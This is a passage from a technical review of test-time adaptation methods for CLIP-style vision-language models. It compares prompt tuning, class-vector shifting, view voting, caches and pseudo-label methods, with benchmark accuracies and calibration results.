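$$-\frac{\partial H(q)}{\partial z_i(a)} = \frac{p_i(a)}{n}\sum_{b} p_i(b)\,\bigl(\log q(a)-\log q(b)\bigr)$$

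Each term compares two classes, and the difference between the logarithms is positive if $a$ has a higher average probability than $b$. The term therefore favours whichever of the two classes is already ahead in the average, even if that class is wrong. A view that gives one class all the probability contributes nothing, because $p_i(a)\,p_i(b)$ is then zero for every pair of different classes. Keeping only the most confident views therefore keeps those with the least influence on the step.

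### Moving the class vectors, or only combining the views

TPT changes the class vectors indirectly, through the text encoder. Sui, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Just Shift It*, proposed changing them directly. Their method, test-time prototype shifting (TPS), computes the class vectors once and gives each a shift $s_c$, which starts at zero:

$$w'_c = \frac{w_c + s_c}{\lVert w_c + s_c\rVert}$$

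TPS makes and filters the views as TPT does, then takes one gradient step on the shifts to lower the same entropy. The gradient for a class vector combines the embeddings of the kept views, so the step tends to move the most probable class's vector towards those views and the vectors of competing classes away from them. TPS then classifies the original image using the shifted vectors.

ZERO, introduced in *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Farina, Franchi and colleagues, 2024), omits the gradient step. It picks the most likely class for each confident view, then chooses the class with the most votes. In the example above, "truck" wins by two votes to one. MTA, introduced in *On the Test-Time Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella and Ayed, 2024), also leaves the text unchanged. It searches for the point where the embeddings of the views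 are densest and uses that point in place of the image's own embedding. During the search, it scores how well each view fits with the others, so outliers such as the crop of the sky count for less.

ZERO and MTA are a useful comparison for the one-vector explanation because they use the same fixed class vectors as zero-shot CLIP. Any errors they correct can therefore be fixed without changing the text embeddings.

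### Results under common conditions

Huang and colleagues put more than 20 adaptation methods into one codebase, a benchmark called TTABC. Besides ImageNet and the ten smaller datasets, it includes four ImageNet variants. ImageNet-V2 has newly collected photos, ImageNet-Sketch has drawings, and ImageNet-R has other depictions such as paintings, toys and origami. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photos that standard ImageNet classifiers tend to get wrong. These are the accuracies with ViT-B/16, in per cent:

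| Method | What it changes | ImageNet | Four variants | Ten smaller datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | nothing | 66.7 | 57.2 | 63.8 |
| TPT | prompt | 68.9 | 59.9 | 65.0 |
| DiffTPT | prompt | 68.2 | 59.1 | 65.1 |
| MTA | picture's embedding | 69.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 |
| ZERO | final vote | 68.9 | 60.9 | 64.1 |
| TPS | class vectors | 70.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |

(DiffTPT is a version of TPT that makes extra views with an image generator.)

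ZERO beats TPT by a point on the ImageNet variants, so much of TPT's gain there probably comes from using several views of the image rather than a better prompt. On the smaller datasets, TPT beats ZERO, but MTA almost matches TPT without changing the text. All the gains on these datasets are about one and a half points or less.

TPS has the best result in every column. Moving the class vectors may help, but TPS also started from better text. Huang and colleagues built its class vectors from many templates and descriptions written by GPT-4, while the other methods by default used the single template "a photo of a {class}". In tests by Sui and colleagues, such text raised accuracy on the four variants from 57.2% to 59.9% before any shift. That gain of 2.7 points is larger than TPS's 2.1-point lead over ZERO. Similarly, TPS scores 54.3% on textures in TTABC, ten points above zero-shot CLIP,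 but Sui and colleagues got 52.7% on the same dataset from GPT-4's descriptions alone.

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, made a fairer comparison by using the same single template for every method. They tested SigLIP as well as CLIP, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Method | CLIP, four variants | CLIP, ten smaller datasets | SigLIP, four variants | SigLIP, ten smaller datasets |
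|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 57.2 | 63.7 | 67.3 | 73.9 |
| TPT | 60.8 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 74.1 |
| MTA | 61.5 | 64.9 | 71.8 | 73.4 |
| ZERO | 62.5 | 63.9 | 72.4 | 71.4 |
| TPS | 61.8 | 64.6 | 72.2 | 73.6 |

With the same text, TPS scores slightly lower than ZERO on the variants. It still beats TPT by one point with CLIP and four points with SigLIP, so shifting the class vectors directly seems to work better than tuning the prompt. But shifting them doesn't clearly beat voting with the original vectors, which is what ZERO does.

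Sheng and colleagues conclude that later methods have improved little on TPT. With the ResNet-50 encoder, none of the six later single-image methods they tested beat TPT on the ten smaller datasets. On the ImageNet variants with ViT-B/16, the largest improvement over TPT was 1.7 points.

Cropping can also remove what the classifier needs. On satellite pictures, ZERO lowered SigLIP's accuracy from 41.3% to 24.5%, perhaps because part of a scene often doesn't show how the land is used. In TTABC, ZERO also lowered CLIP's accuracy from 25.5% to 23.0% on ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage, which cropping doesn't remove.

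### What a shared shift can do

Sui and colleagues also compared TPS with and without the shift, keeping the text the same. On the four ImageNet variants, the shift raised accuracy from 57.2% to 61.6% with the plain template and from 59.9% to 64.2% with their best text. The gain is about the same in both cases, so the shift adds a benefit that better descriptions don't.

They then tried a single shift shared by all classes. Such a shift would cancel out, like the shared part of the modality gap, if TPS didn't rescale the vectors to length 1 afterwards. The shared shift still raised accuracy from 59.9% to 62.9%, about 70% of the gain from separate shifts. Most of the remaining gain came from ImageNet-A, where separate shifts got 60.8% and the shared one got 56.6%. On ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, the two had nearly equal accuracy.

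Most of the benefit of TPS evidently doesn't require a separate correction for each class. If TPS worked mainly by moving one misplaced class vector to suit an unusual image, a shared shift should have helped much less. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the rescaling does change the class vectors relative to one another.

### Views, filtering and gradient steps

Huang and colleagues varied the parts of TPT and TPS separately on ImageNet-A. Increasing the number of views raised accuracy by 3.8 points for TPT and 7.5 for TPS, with a single gradient step in each case. This table shows the effect of filtering the 64 views and of taking more steps, in per cent:

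| Views kept | Gradient steps | TPT | TPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 49.1 | 50.8 |
| Most confident half | 1 | 50.2 | 54.5 |
| Most confident tenth | 1 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| Most confident tenth | 5 | 54.9 | 59.2 |
| Most confident tenth | 20 | 56.1 | 59.2 |

Without filtering, TPS gets 50.8%, barely above the 50.5% that Sui and colleagues measured for similar text with no shift. So shifting the class vectors helps little on these images unless the method first filters for good views.

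The type of view also affects accuracy. By default, Huang and colleagues made the views with AugMix, which also distorts the picture. Using plain crops and flips instead raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 58.5% to 62.0% for TPS and from 52.0% to 53.8% for TPT.

Extra gradient steps raise TPT's accuracy on ImageNet-A by four points over 20 steps, to 56.1%, but ZERO reaches the same accuracy with no steps. This is probably because TPT makes its final prediction from the original image, so information from the views can only reach that prediction through the gradient steps, while ZERO predicts directly from the views.

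Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested this more directly by taking the answer from the averaged views, with and without a gradient step. On ImageNet-A, selecting the views accounted for 18.94 percentage points, averaging them for 2.13, and the gradient step for −0.03. The gain from selection is larger than the whole improvement over zero-shot CLIP, which is only about 12 points. Selection therefore partly undoes harm from the method's own crops, some of which miss the object.

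The reset after each picture is necessary. When Huang and colleagues let TPT's changes build up from one picture to the next, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 50.6% on the first 500 pictures to 8.8% on the fifth 500. In a further test, they used the true labels to select only views that CLIP classified correctly, and the collapse did not occur. The damage thus comes from learning from wrong answers. (Some methods store evidence from earlier pictures in a safer way.)

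### Time and memory

TPT is slow because each gradient passes back through the text encoder for every class. In TTABC, TPT takes 0.35 seconds per image on ImageNet-A, compared with 0.21 for TPS and roughly 0.10 to 0.15 for most methods that need no gradients. DiffTPT takes 21 seconds because it generates new images, and it does not improve on TPT on the ImageNet variants.

TPT needs more computing resources as the number of classes grows. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Sheng and colleagues found that TPT used 14.7 GB of memory, compared with 1.6 GB for ZERO and 1.5 GB for TPS. Running times depend more on the implementation. Farina and colleagues describe ZERO as almost ten times faster than prompt tuning, but in Sheng and colleagues' test ZERO took 384 seconds to process 1,000 images, compared with 442 seconds for TPT.

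### Why agreement can make an error worse

Using several views of an image helps when the error depends on the crop. If a truck is small in the picture, or a car stands in front of it, a tighter crop may show the truck alone.

Atypical instances are a different problem, because most crops of an unusual animal show the same unusual features. In an invented example, CLIP gives a photo of an Arctic fox a 55% probability of being a wolf. A crop of the ears and muzzle gets 60% for "fox", a crop of the body 80% for "wolf", and a crop of white fur against snow 90% for "wolf". The two most confident views are both wrong. Keeping only those two discards the one correct view and raises the average probability of "wolf" to 85%, and a gradient step would raise it further.

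The crops in this example agree because they come from the same photo, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent photos. If the class vector for "fox" is too far from white foxes, it will also be too far from most crops of a white fox.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured how well confidence identifies the views that are classified correctly. In 49% to 73% of all errors, at least one of the 64 views was right although the averaged answer was wrong, so a better selection of views could have fixed the error. They then paired one right and one wrong view of the same picture and checked how often the right one had the lower entropy. With a ViT encoder, this happened 78.8% of the time over all pictures, but only 50.3% of the time for the fixable errors, which is about chance.

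This result could have arisen only because the pictures chosen were ones on which the confident views were wrong. To rule that out, they used a random half of each picture's views to decide whether the error was fixable and measured the ranking on the other half. On the fixable errors, selecting views by entropy gave the right answer 20.2% of the time, compared with 17.2% for selecting at random and 84.0% for selecting with the help of the true label. Luck inflates the 84.0% figure, as it does the best-of-eight-templates result.

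Sukumar and Thayasiyam ranked the views partly by how much of the original picture each one showed, rather than by entropy alone, which raised average accuracy over 15 datasets from 63.2% to 64.2%. They could not explain the improvement. Their method had two settings fitted to labelled data, while the standard entropy rule had none, so some of the gain may come from the fitting.

None of these experiments reports accuracy separately for typical and atypical members of a class. The large gains on ImageNet-A may not reflect better accuracy on atypical members, since its photos can also be difficult because of the viewpoint, the background or other objects, and a good crop can remove some of those difficulties.

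### Higher confidence without matching accuracy

Sheng and colleagues also checked whether CLIP's confidence still matches its accuracy after adaptation. They grouped the answers by confidence into 20 bins and computed the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{20}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $n$ the total. If a model is 85% confident in every answer but only 60% of them are right, the error is 25 points. These are the averages with CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder, in percentage points:

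| Method | Ten smaller datasets | ImageNet and its four variants |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| TPT | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| MTA | 12.2 | 21.0 |
| TPS | 21.2 | 36.5 |

ZERO is missing because its votes don't provide a probability. With the same encoder, TPS raised accuracy by only one point on the smaller datasets and about three on the ImageNet variants. Its confidence therefore grew much faster than its accuracy, as one would expect from a step that strengthens whichever class is ahead.

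*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a repair. If adaptation has made CLIP more confident about a picture than it was before, the method divides all the class scores by a number just large enough to restore the original entropy:

$$H\!\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z^{\text{adapted}}}{T}\right)\right)=H\!\left(p^{\text{zero-shot}}\right),\qquad T\ge 1$$

Dividing every score by the same $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes. In the invented example, CLIP would again assign "wolf" a probability of only 55%, but it would still classify the Arctic fox as a wolf.

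## Adjusting class vectors to a whole dataset or domain

A collection of unlabelled photos from the same setting can show where CLIP puts different members of a class, which crops of a single photo can't. If most of the pictures that CLIP classifies as foxes lie to one side of the "fox" vector, the vector is probably in the wrong place for this collection, and moving it towards them may correct some doubtful cases. These methods use CLIP's own predictions, known as pseudo-labels, in place of true labels.

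### Learning class vectors from pseudo-labels

Qian, Xu and Hu (2023), in *Intra-Modal Proxy Learning for Zero-Shot Visual Categorization with CLIP*, first work out what the best class vectors would be if every image had a label. Up to scaling, the best vector for class $j$ is

$$w_j^{*} \;\propto\; \sum_{i:\,y_i=j}(1-p_{ij})\,x_i \;-\; \sum_{k:\,y_k\neq j}p_{kj}\,x_k$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its label, and $p_{ij}$ the probability that the classifier gives it for class $j$. Members of the class pull the vector towards themselves, most strongly if the classifier is unsure of them. Images of other classes push it away if the classifier tends to mistake them for class $j$.

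The best vector is therefore a combination of image embeddings. A text vector generally isn't, because of the modality gap, so Qian and colleagues conclude that text vectors can't be ideal for classifying images. However, the part of a text vector at right angles to all the image embeddings doesn't affect any score. Qian and colleagues also prove that if the remaining parts of the text vectors pointed in the ideal directions, the text vectors would give the same predictions as the ideal ones, at a different temperature. So the errors come from remaining parts that point in the wrong directions, not from the gap alone.

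Their method, InMaP, works like this:

1. Classify all the unlabelled images with the text vectors and keep the probabilities as pseudo-labels.
2. Adjust the pseudo-labels so that every class gets the same total.
3. If an image now has more than 60% for one class, raise that to 100%.
4. Starting from the image embeddings, learn one new vector per class that reproduces the pseudo-labels as closely as possible.
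5. Classify the images with the new vectors.

CLIP can improve when its class vectors are fitted to its own predictions, used as pseudo-labels. The likely reason is that one vector per class can't fit every pseudo-label, so it fits what most of the images have in common, and scattered mistakes have little effect.

On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, InMaP raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.6%. Accuracy was also 72.6% when Qian and colleagues learned the vectors from ImageNet's unlabelled training images and applied them to the validation images. One fixed vector per class therefore classifies new images more accurately than the text vector does, and InMaP doesn't need the test images to learn it. The wording of the prompt also matters less with InMaP. Using seven templates instead of one raised accuracy by 2.0 points without InMaP and by 0.6 points with it.

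### Learning from a stream of images

InMaP needs a whole collection of images at once. Other methods process images one at a time and keep a record of earlier ones. Huang and colleagues include several of these methods in TTABC.

TDA stores, for each class, a few images that CLIP assigned to it with high confidence. A new picture scores higher on a class if it resembles that class's stored images. Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Aware Prototype Learning with Negative Contrast*, write out the usual form of such a cache, which amounts to

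$$s_c(v)=v^{\top}w_c+\alpha\sum_{u\in C_c}\exp\bigl(-\beta\,(1-v^{\top}u)\bigr)$$

Here $C_c$ contains the stored embeddings for class $c$, $\alpha$ sets their weight relative to the text, and $\beta$ sets how quickly a stored image loses influence as it becomes less similar to the new one. TDA also has a second cache, which holds uncertain images and is used to lower the scores of classes that are easily confused. Because a class has several stored images, the boundaries between classes can be curved.

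ECALP links each image to similar images and to the class texts, then spreads labels along the links. DoTA keeps a running estimate of where each class's images are centred and how far they spread in each direction. OnZeta uses CLIP's predictions so far to estimate how common each class is.

PTA, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, replaces the cache with one running average per class. Each new picture $v$ moves the average $P_c$ of every class a little:

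$$P_c \leftarrow (1-\beta_c)\,P_c+\beta_c\,v,\qquad \beta_c=1-e^{-p_c/20}$$

where $p_c$ is CLIP's probability for the class. A probability of 100% moves the average about 5% of the way to the picture, and a probability of 10% moves it about 0.5%. PTA mixes in a little of the text vector and adds the resulting probabilities to CLIP's original ones.

With the same prompts for all methods, average accuracy on ten datasets was 65.6% for zero-shot CLIP, 68.0% for TDA and 69.4% for PTA. TDA, which stores several images per class, did worse than PTA, which keeps one running average per class, although the two methods also differ in which images they learn from.

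### Laptops and desktop computers

Zhu and colleagues use "laptop" and "desktop computer" to motivate their method, ProtoMM. The two text vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.69. A picture of a laptop scores 0.67 and 0.63 on the two names, and a picture of a desktop computer scores 0.65 on both. (Similarities between pictures and names are usually closer to 0.25 in CLIP, so these figures have probably been rescaled.)

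To see how unlabelled pictures could help, put everything on a circle, as with the foxes and wolves. A cosine of 0.69 corresponds to about 46°, so "laptop" is at 0°, "desktop computer" at 46°, and the boundary at 23°. The angles of the pictures are invented:

| Picture | Angle | Answer with text vectors | Answer after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, open | 6° | laptop ✓ | laptop ✓ |
| Laptop, from the side | 12° | laptop ✓ | laptop ✓ |
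| Laptop on a cluttered desk | 28° | desktop ✗ | laptop ✓ |
| Closed laptop with a separate monitor | 44° | desktop ✗ | desktop ✗ |
| Three desktop computers | 48°, 56°, 64° | desktop ✓ | desktop ✓ |

Suppose the update replaces each text vector with the average vector of the pictures that CLIP confidently assigns to the class. The laptop at 28° is too close to the boundary to be included. The "laptop" vector then moves to 9°, the "desktop computer" vector to 53°, and the boundary to 31°, so CLIP now classifies the laptop on the cluttered desk correctly.

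The picture of the closed laptop with a separate monitor is still misclassified. Because CLIP wrongly gave it a high score for "desktop computer", it was also one of the four pictures that determined the new vector for that class.

ProtoMM itself keeps 50 descriptions and 25 image points per class. It compares these with 50 views of the picture by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one weighted set of points to another. The image points start at the average of the descriptions. When ProtoMM gives a class a probability of at least 80%, it moves that class's image points towards the most useful views:

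$$e \leftarrow \frac{w\,e+\theta\,x}{w+\theta}$$

where $e$ is an image point with weight $w$, and $x$ is a view with weight $\theta$. With many points per class, ProtoMM could in principle cover the unusual laptop, but only after it had confidently labelled a similar picture as a laptop.

Zhu and colleagues show the pair becoming easier to separate as the stream goes on, but they give no scores for the pair after the updates. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, ProtoMM got 69.0% without updating the image points and 72.0% with the updates. The benefit may be smaller than this 3-point gain, because AWT, an earlier method that matches views and descriptions in much the same way but doesn't build up image points, got 71.3% in their tests.

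### Results on fine-grained datasets

These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, that Huang and colleagues measured in TTABC with ViT-B/16. TPT and TPS use one picture at a time, while the last four methods also use earlier pictures.

| Method | Ten smaller datasets | Car models | Aircraft variants | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.8 | 65.5 | 23.8 | 42.0 |
| TPT | 65.0 | 67.0 | 23.7 | 42.0 |
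| TPS | 65.2 | 68.5 | 25.8 | 42.6 |
| DoTA | 65.9 | 70.4 | 25.5 | 39.4 |
| TDA | 66.5 | 66.8 | 23.6 | 54.1 |
| ECALP | 68.0 | 68.5 | 26.0 | 55.2 |
| OnZeta | 69.4 | 70.7 | 27.3 | 58.0 |

Satellite images account for a large part of some methods' average gains. Without them, TDA's average gain falls from 2.7 to 1.7 points. OnZeta's falls proportionally less, from 5.6 to 4.5, so its advantage is more general, although it lost two points on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects.

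Huang and colleagues explain that fine-grained datasets often contain specialised classes far from what CLIP learned in training, and that altered copies of one picture can't supply the missing information. A crop of a BMW shows the same car in the same light. Other BMWs of the same model differ in colour, angle and background, and averaging their image vectors cancels much of that variation while keeping what they share. The average can therefore show whether the shared part is far from the text vector.

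The results differ on the four ImageNet variants, where OnZeta averages 59.9% and TDA 58.5%, below ZERO's 60.9% and TPS's 63.0%. The class names are mostly ordinary words that CLIP already handles fairly well, and a good crop can remove a distracting background, which using pictures of other objects can't do.

Accuracy improves much less on aircraft variants than on car models. CLIP initially classifies under a quarter of the aircraft correctly, so over three quarters of its pseudo-labels are wrong. Qian and colleagues prove an upper limit on the distance between the vectors learned from pseudo-labels and the ideal ones, and this limit grows with the errors in the pseudo-labels. Goswami and colleagues reached 50.6% on aircraft with 16 correctly labelled pictures per class, so much better vectors exist, but CLIP's pseudo-labels are too inaccurate to learn them from.

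### How much comes from assuming balanced classes

InMaP's second step balances the predictions across classes, assuming that all classes are equally common. If CLIP classifies 70 of 100 photos as cars and 30 as trucks, balancing raises the probability of "truck" for every photo until the totals are 50 each, so about 20 of the most truck-like "cars" become "trucks". This corrects many errors if the collection contains 50 trucks, but creates new ones if it contains 30.

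Qian and colleagues tested InMaP with and without balancing. These are the results with ViT-B/16, in per cent:

| Dataset | Text vectors | New vectors, no balancing | New vectors, with balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| Car models | 66.3 | 68.0 | 73.0 |
| Aircraft variants | 23.1 | 23.6 | 28.4 |
| Satellite images | 50.2 | 53.6 | 64.0 |
| Average of 13 datasets | 65.8 | 67.3 | 71.4 |

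On average, nearly three quarters of the gain depends on balancing, which assumes that images are spread evenly across the classes. This is true of ImageNet's validation set but will rarely be true of a user's own photos. Qian and colleagues chose a less balanced target for two of the 13 datasets because it worked better, but a user without labels would have to guess when to do this.

With the ResNet-50 encoder, balancing without learning new vectors raised ImageNet accuracy from 60.3% to 62.5%, almost two thirds of the gain from the full InMaP method, which reached 63.7%. Balancing multiplies each class's probability by a factor that is the same for every picture, apart from a final rescaling. This is equivalent to adding a constant to each class's score. Much of InMaP's benefit therefore comes from lowering the scores of classes that CLIP predicts too often, rather than from better class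 vectors.

TTABC doesn't separate these two effects for OnZeta, which also uses class frequencies. OnZeta's lead over TDA may come partly from test sets that happen to suit it.

### Cars and trucks with adapted prompts

On VisDA-2017, a better image encoder barely improved zero-shot CLIP's average on cars and trucks. Prompts adapted to the dataset do more. Singha and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with two such methods. DAPL, introduced by Chunjiang Ge and colleagues in 2022, learns prompts for each domain, in this case computer-generated pictures and real photos. AD-CLIP, which Singha and colleagues developed themselves, builds each prompt from a description of the domain's style and from features of the individual picture. Singha and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

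| Encoder and class | Zero-shot CLIP | DAPL | AD-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, car | 76.7 | 75.4 | 78.6 |
| ViT-B/16, truck | 60.5 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L/14, car | 69.2 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| ViT-L/14, truck | 69.1 | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| ViT-L/14, bicycle | 91.1 | 91.6 | 93.2 |
| ViT-L/14, bus | 92.0 | 92.9 | 95.2 |

With ViT-B/16, DAPL gains three points on trucks and loses one on cars, which could come from only moving the boundary between the two. With ViT-L/14, DAPL and AD-CLIP both improve on both classes, and AD-CLIP gains 9.9 points on cars and 4.1 on trucks. Moving the boundary between cars and trucks can't by itself improve both, so the methods must either separate the two classes better or make fewer mistakes with other classes, such as people. Car and truck are still AD-CLIP's two worst classes.

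Both methods also train on VisDA-2017's labelled computer-generated pictures, so they aren't zero-shot. Those labels may not help much. With ViT-L/14, AD-CLIP averaged 89.4% over all 12 classes when it trained only on the labelled pictures, compared with 89.1% for zero-shot CLIP. The full method, which also uses unlabelled real photos, averaged 92.7%.

Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-Agnostic Mutual Prompting for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, similarly found that removing the training signal from the labelled images made only a marginal difference to DAPL. They also argue that images of one class vary too much for a single class-level prompt to fit them all. Their method, DAMP, therefore adjusts the text embedding to each image, and the image embedding to the prompt. AD-CLIP's prompts also depend on the image, so its results can't show how much a vector fixed for the whole domain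 would achieve. DAPL is a better test of such fixed vectors, and its gains are smaller than AD-CLIP's.

### When pseudo-labels reinforce a confusion

Suppose a collection has 100 cars and 100 trucks, and CLIP labels 77 of the cars and 40 of the trucks as cars. Over a third of the pictures used to compute the new "car" vector are then trucks. CLIP's errors are also systematic. If it mainly mistakes pickups for cars, the "car" vector will move towards pickups and the "truck" vector towards lorries. Accuracy on trucks overall could rise while accuracy on pickups falls.

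Keeping only CLIP's high-confidence predictions helps remove low-confidence mistakes, but no threshold removes a mistake made with full confidence. Zhu and colleagues found that a threshold of 80% worked best for ProtoMM. A lower threshold let in more wrong labels, and a higher one left too few images to learn from.

Wrong entries can also stay in a cache for a long time. In the PTA experiments, the accuracy of cache methods on Caltech101 sometimes fell as more pictures arrived. PTA seems less sensitive to early mistakes. When the researchers moved confidently misclassified pictures to the start of the stream, its average accuracy stayed between 69.8% and 69.9%, perhaps because each picture has only a small influence and updates several classes at once.

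PTA needs its text vectors. Without them, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.1%, no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that averages of images alone collapse. A numerical fault could also be involved, because PTA's final answer still includes CLIP's original probabilities, which should have kept accuracy well above chance.

Qiao and colleagues point out that a rare class may appear a few times early on and then not again, leaving its stored examples few, noisy and easily lost. Their method gives rare classes more room in the cache and supplements long-absent ones with artificial features based on similar classes. It also trains the text vectors to move away from the most similar wrong class, which directly targets confusion between pairs such as car and truck.

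### When most classes are absent

A personal photo album may contain only four of 1,000 candidate classes. Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, showed that having so few of the classes present can ruin adaptation. They tested TransCLIP, which repeatedly assigns images to classes and refits each class's centre and spread to its images. Such methods tend to give each class an equal number of images.

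If an album contains only tabby cats, the class "Egyptian cat" still gets a share of them. Its centre moves towards those images, so it gets more in the next round. An absent class can therefore gain images that CLIP originally classified correctly.

Zanella and colleagues' remedy, StatA, ties each class to its text vector. The new centre is

$$\mu_c=\beta_c\,\bar{x}_c+(1-\beta_c)\,w_c,\qquad \beta_c=\frac{n_c}{n_c+1}$$

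where $n_c$ is the number of images assigned to the class and $\bar{x}_c$ is their average. With no images, the centre stays at the text vector. One image moves it halfway to that image, and nine move it 90% of the way to their average.

In *GRAFT*, Rahman and Maass object that StatA leaves an absent class at its text vector even if the present classes show that all the text vectors are off in a similar direction. Their method links each class to the five with the most similar names. Leaving out some scaling, it chooses the displacements $d_c$ from the text vectors that minimise

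$$\sum_c n_c\lVert d_c-e_c\rVert^2+\sum_c\lVert d_c\rVert^2+4\sum_{c\sim c'}a_{cc'}\lVert d_c-d_{c'}\rVert^2$$

Here $e_c$ is the displacement estimated from the class's own images, and $a_{cc'}$ measures how similar two linked names are. The first term pulls the class's displacement toward $e_c$, the second keeps the class near its text vector, and the third makes related classes move together. A class with no images moves by about 80% of a weighted average of its neighbours' displacements.

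GRAFT also estimates which classes are present. In a batch of 64 images, a class with 16 of them counts as 33 times as likely in advance as a class with none. These are average accuracies over 11 datasets with ViT-B/16, in per cent:

| Method | 64 images, 1–4 classes | 1,000 images, 5–25 classes | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 65.2 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| TransCLIP | 38.9 | 56.5 | 70.3 |
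| StatA | 70.4 | 69.7 | 69.9 |
| GRAFT | 72.0 | 70.5 | 70.2 |

StatA prevents the collapse with almost no loss of accuracy on whole datasets, and GRAFT adds up to 1.6 points. The links between related classes seem to matter. With 2–10 classes per batch, GRAFT's accuracy was 70.7%, but it fell to 69.2% when the links were random.

When few classes are present, some of the gain comes from shortening the list of possible answers. Estimating which classes are present, without moving any vectors, raised accuracy on the smallest batches from 65.2% to 67.4%, about a third of GRAFT's gain. This estimate helps identify a pickup if the album contains no cars, but not if it contains both pickups and cars.

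StatA's gains on whole datasets are also uneven. Satellite images improved by 19 points, car models by 2.4 and aircraft variants not at all.

### Correcting a shared displacement

Rahman and Maass also tested a version that moves all the class vectors by the same displacement $d$. With ordinary CLIP scores, this would cancel out. GRAFT instead measures the distance between an image $x$ and the centre of each class. If the spread is the same in every direction, the score is

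$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-(w_c+d)\rVert^2 = x\cdot w_c-w_c\cdot d+\text{terms that are the same for every class}$$

The displacement therefore adds a constant to each class's score, as balancing does. It lowers the scores of classes whose text vectors point in the direction of $d$, whatever the picture shows. This could offset the advantage of a name like "fig", which has a high similarity to ImageNet's pictures in general.

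The shared displacement scored 68.3% on whole datasets and achieved about three fifths of GRAFT's gain over zero-shot CLIP. Some of that improvement comes from another part of the method, which encourages similar images to get the same label. Separate displacements for each class, without links between classes, scored 69.9%.

Moving each class's text vector separately can correct one that is off for most of the class's images. But InMaP, StatA and GRAFT still use the same vector or centre per class for every picture in the collection. If the "fox" vector moves towards the average fox, an Arctic fox just beyond the class boundary may then be classified correctly, but one far beyond it will still be misclassified, because the vector doesn't adjust to individual pictures.

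Whether an animal is atypical also depends on the collection. In photos from the Arctic, most foxes may be white Arctic foxes. A vector adjusted to those photos could fit them well if CLIP labels enough of them correctly at first. Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP recognised 52% of Arctic foxes, which might be enough. It recognised only 14% of gibbons as apes, so most pseudo-labels in a collection of gibbons would be wrong.
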